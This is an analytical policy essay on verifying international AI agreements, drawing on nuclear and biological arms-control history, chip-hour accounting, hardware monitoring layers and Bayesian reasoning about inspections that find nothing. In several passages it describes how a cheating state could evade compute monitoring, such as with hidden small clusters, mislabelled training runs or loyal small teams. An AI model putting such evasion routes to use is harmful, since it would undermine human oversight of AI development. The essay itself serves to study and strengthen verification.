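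Limiting inspection to the largest training runs leaves out small developers that could also be dangerous. A company that downloads a strong open-weight model and trains it further to attack networks may use far too little computing power to reach any threshold. Inspectors could cover such companies by choosing models based on what they can do instead of how much computing power was used to train them, but then someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the rules applied to it.

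## What verification between rival states would need

Neither the European Commission nor the US government can send inspectors into a Chinese data centre unless China agrees. Rival states have agreed to some inspections of their nuclear work, and that experience is the best available guide to what inspections under an AI agreement could establish.

Inspectors have to check that what a state declared is true (*correctness*) and that it left nothing out (*completeness*). Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors don't know whether an undeclared site exists or where it would be.

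### What nuclear inspectors learned

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the correctness of states' declarations of nuclear material. Inspectors visited the declared sites to see that none of the material was missing. The agency could also demand a *special inspection* elsewhere, but it has done so only in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in effect given up this right by not using it, because such a demand can set off a major crisis. Kelley says the agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary.

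Inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American national laboratory PNNL, traces the reforms that followed to events in South Africa and North Korea as well as Iraq. The main reform was the model *Additional Protocol* of 1997. States that adopt it declare more of their nuclear industry and research, and they let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples to test for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, so a state that is hiding something can decline to sign.

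South Africa gave the inspectors an unusually good chance to check whether a country's declaration was complete. It signed a full inspection agreement in September 1991, after secretly dismantling its nuclear weapons, and did not mention them in its declaration. Other countries had long suspected it had a weapons programme, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to check the declaration for omissions.

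The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors tried to verify what South Africa had declared. They studied factory records going back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years. They calculated how much uranium-235 had entered each enrichment plant and how much had left in the product and the waste. They also checked declared production against the electricity the pilot plant had used since 1980. South Africa let them visit every place they asked to see, including an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert.

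The uranium-235 accounts did not balance at either enrichment plant. South Africa said the managers of the pilot plant had measured the waste carelessly because it had so little value. The inspectors thought poor measurement could explain both gaps, since the other records were consistent. In September 1992 they reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons.

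The inspectors then re-examined the production records. By September 1993 they had concluded that the declared stock of highly enriched uranium matched what the pilot plant could have made, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. So their accounts of the uranium had been fairly sound, but they had not learned from them what the uranium was for. Checking the weapons work was harder, because South Africa had destroyed most of the records along with the bombs. The agency did not list South Africa among the states with no sign of undeclared nuclear activity until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the first declaration.

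Inspectors could draw up a similar balance for an AI data centre by counting chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the chips average 40 percent of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of the total. An owner who can account for 95 percent of the year's chip-hours has shown that the rest were too few for such a run. The missing 5 percent would still be enough for six runs of 10^25 FLOP. The method also depends on honest records, since an owner could record a training run as work for customers.

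Accounting for nuclear material can miss copied weapon designs, as Libya's case shows. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, Western intelligence agencies already knew a lot about its purchases from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. Kelley reports that they were all surprised to learn that Libya also had drawings and instructions for a bomb. Copying a document doesn't change how much uranium anyone has. Likewise, a state that stole a trained AI model would have no training run to account for.

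### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale, has no inspection system. One reason is that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The factory around it may also contain valuable commercial secrets.

Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. The two properties that matter most are how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, whereas military biotechnology is hard to distinguish from the biotechnology used throughout medicine and industry.

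Ordinary politics also contributed. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection protocol for the convention but disagreed about commercial confidentiality, research into defences against biological weapons, and export controls. States agreed to nuclear inspections despite some of the same disputes. The technology probably made a deal on biological weapons harder but not impossible.

### How much a rival can safely reveal

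*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an inspection has to reveal enough to convince one side that the other is complying, but may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war or an arms race. If no level of access is both convincing and safe, the two sides won't reach a deal.

Their mathematical model makes the first requirement precise. Leaving out a small adjustment for the delay before rewards arrive, a state will keep to an agreement if

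(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch the cheating if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the state's benefit from the agreement, which it loses if its cheating is exposed or succeeds. G is what the state gains if its cheating succeeds, and k is the cost of trying to cheat.

Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If cheating has a 10 percent chance of success each month, monitors need to catch at least 33 percent of attempts each month. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they need to catch 88 percent. An agreement about something a state can build quickly therefore needs much better monitoring. This is a serious problem for AI because a large training run may take 100 days, and extra training in one dangerous skill may take only a few.

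Coe and Vaynman test the argument on several negotiations. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could easily see it. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have verified compliance. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

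In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time. American officials then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors narrower access. At one factory, a sensor checked whether each missile that left was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

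Iraq after 1991 was a harder case. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors needed access to both, but the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed these inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

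Coe and Vaynman think the United States would have accepted that Iraq had disarmed if inspectors had been able to go everywhere. Kelley's account gives some reason to doubt this, since a government can ignore inspectors even when they are right. By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively, and the IAEA had thoroughly documented that the country no longer had a nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway.

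Governments also choose how much doubt they will tolerate. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

### Applying this to AI data centres

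Rival states can use satellites and spies to watch the largest AI data centres being built, but these don't reveal what the chips are doing. Inspectors would need information from inside to learn that, and states might resist providing it, as Iraq did in the 1990s when it restricted UN weapons inspectors' access to Saddam Hussein's palaces.

The same cluster may serve customers, train new models, analyse intelligence and run military programmes. Daley explains that an inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading developer organises its work. The inspector might even be able to steal a copy of the model, which a nuclear inspector could not do with a bomb.

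Better analysis doesn't necessarily make verification easier. AI systems could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out a rival's plans. Daley argues that states will respond by sharing less data, which creates more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. The proposed remedy is to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

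Ideally, inspectors would have a tool like the missile sensor, which let them answer one question and revealed little else. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe another example from the 1987 treaty, a neutron detector that could tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same. They point out that no comparable physical measurement can detect a harmful AI system in advance. A power meter may help inspectors work out whether a chip is training a model, but it can't measure how dangerous the model is.

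Daley also argues that the leading country has little reason to give its rival any warning if it thinks a small lead in AI could become permanent, and better sensors wouldn't change that. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the other side can always offer enough to make a deal worthwhile when inspections carry no risk, but it is hard to see what offer would be enough for a government that expects to win everything.

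### Three tasks and six layers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verifying an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to watch the chips they know about, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find hidden chips. The eight proposals they reviewed focus mostly on known chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for uses of AI that involve thousands of chips for several months:

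| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips keep secure records of what they run | States may not trust the chips or their suppliers |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up | Analysis probably needs a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
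| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, interception and hacking | Hard to prove the findings to others |

States could use the last three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress, and recent work supports this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a network tap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip, including when it was used to train a model secretly during declared work for customers. That is a sensible first experiment, but a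 real data centre has thousands of chips and an owner who may try to disguise the signal.

States may not have to wait for this technology. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often take its place. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner could switch those chips off while the inspectors watched.

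This is probably right technically, but it makes the political problem worse. The main advantage of the unfinished devices is that they would reveal less than a person walking through the building. Without them, an agreement signed soon would have to rely on in-person inspection, the kind of access rivals find most threatening. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that operators could add to existing chips without letting confidential data leave the site, but it still needs guards and inspectors to check that the devices are wired correctly.

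Tracking new chips should be easier, because few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. Only three companies make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production, though at enormous cost.

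### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as the number needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size. Two put the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The table shows what a cheat would need to reach each limit in 100 days, if H100s averaged 40 percent of their peak speed and used about 1 kilowatt each:

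| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.29 MW |

Satellites would very probably reveal the 290 MW site, but the other two are well below about 10 MW, the smallest size that analysts can reliably find. A cheating state could also take a year and use less than a third as many chips.

The limits on computing power would have to fall as training methods became more efficient. Monitoring known chips would cost more because the rules would cover more sites, but inspectors could still check each site. Hidden sites would become smaller and more numerous.

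Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. If inspectors could account for all new chips, a state that cheated would have to use chips hidden before the agreement began. Those would gradually wear out, so the danger from them might shrink even if nobody found them. The starting count would still be difficult, since perhaps a million chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

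The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an agreement that would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that, under this threshold alone, a cheat could link many smaller, unregistered clusters into one training run. MIRI's researchers added a limit on memory, which they estimate would nearly double the cost of such an operation. They also rely on whistleblowers and surprise inspections, because the operation would need technicians at tens of thousands of places. This is a reasonable argument that a huge secret training run would be caught, but it applies less well to a small secret laboratory.

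### Restrictions on research

Research produces more efficient methods, so some proposals would restrict it too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions or make violations harder. They include protected channels for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, permanent auditors, and sting operations.

The main difficulty is that research can require very little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than the computing power of eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could do this in under four days. They would draw about as much power as three electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such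 cluster in the world.

A secret team experimenting on eight chips would eventually need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas were any good. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important ideas help much more at large scale. If inspectors reviewed the code for all large training runs, they could look for unfamiliar methods that might have come from banned research. The team could avoid this check only if its cluster were also secret.

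A secret project also needs skilled researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview and monitor many of them. But a government could use the same powers to persecute opponents or suppress harmless research. Monitoring people will also matter less if AI systems come to do most of the research, because a secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any employees who might report it.

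### What it means to find nothing

Most inspections of an honest state will find nothing, and so will some inspections of a dishonest one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is cheating. A search that would detect cheating 80 percent of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance of cheating is now

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 percent.

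If the search would detect cheating only 30 percent of the time, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7 percent.

A weak search should therefore hardly reassure anyone. For AI, nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, because nobody has tested a full verification system against people trying to cheat it.

Combining several weak methods seems like an obvious solution. If six methods each detect cheating 30 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all six will miss it only 12 percent of the time. But a careful cheat may defeat several methods with the same precaution. The table compares three possibilities, in all of which each method catches 30 percent of secret projects:

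| How the methods overlap | Chance that all six miss a secret project | Chance of cheating after all six find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Their failures are unrelated | 12% | 1.3% |
| Half of secret projects defeat every method; each method catches 60% of the others | 50% | 5.3% |
| All six catch the same projects | 70% | 7.2% |

In the middle row, six methods reassure the analyst less than a single method that works 80 percent of the time.

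Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". They are independent in the sense that a flaw in a chip's design won't stop an employee from talking. But network taps and sensors only monitor chips that inspectors already know about, so neither can detect a secret site. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies depend on an insider revealing the secret, whether willingly or through carelessness. A small, loyal team at an undeclared site could therefore defeat most of the six layers at once, though interception, hacking or records of where its chips went might still expose it.

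### Which rules states could verify now

Some rules would be much easier to check than others:

| Rule | Could rival states verify it now? | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips stay in declared data centres | Yes, if inspectors can enter and install cameras | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New AI chips go only to monitored sites | Yes, if the countries that make them cooperate | Koopmanschap and Barten |
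| Known data centres do no banned training | Only with constant access, and by switching off chips that inspectors can't check | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre | Mostly, above 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner isn't concealing it | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| The model a developer uses is the one that testers examined | Probably not securely enough against a hostile state | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
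| Nobody does banned research | Partly, at known organisations; small secret projects could escape | Scher |

Several of these judgments come from people who want such agreements, and the judgments mostly concern what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, while Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable today, but it cites a warning that the most demanding audits, which include surprise visits and taking sample chips apart, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

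Even a verifiable rule may not limit the danger states care about, since extra test-time computation can make a model more capable without a new training run. Inspectors would also have to work quickly, because they can't undo a violation once the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

Export controls could let governments try some of these methods before rivals agree on anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that sellers or governments could check the location of exported chips by video, with an auditor directing someone through the data centre. Buyers have a reason to accept this because they want the chips. The United States could learn how often such checks catch smuggled chips and how much else they reveal, though a buyer who depends on American chips will accept more intrusive checks than China would.
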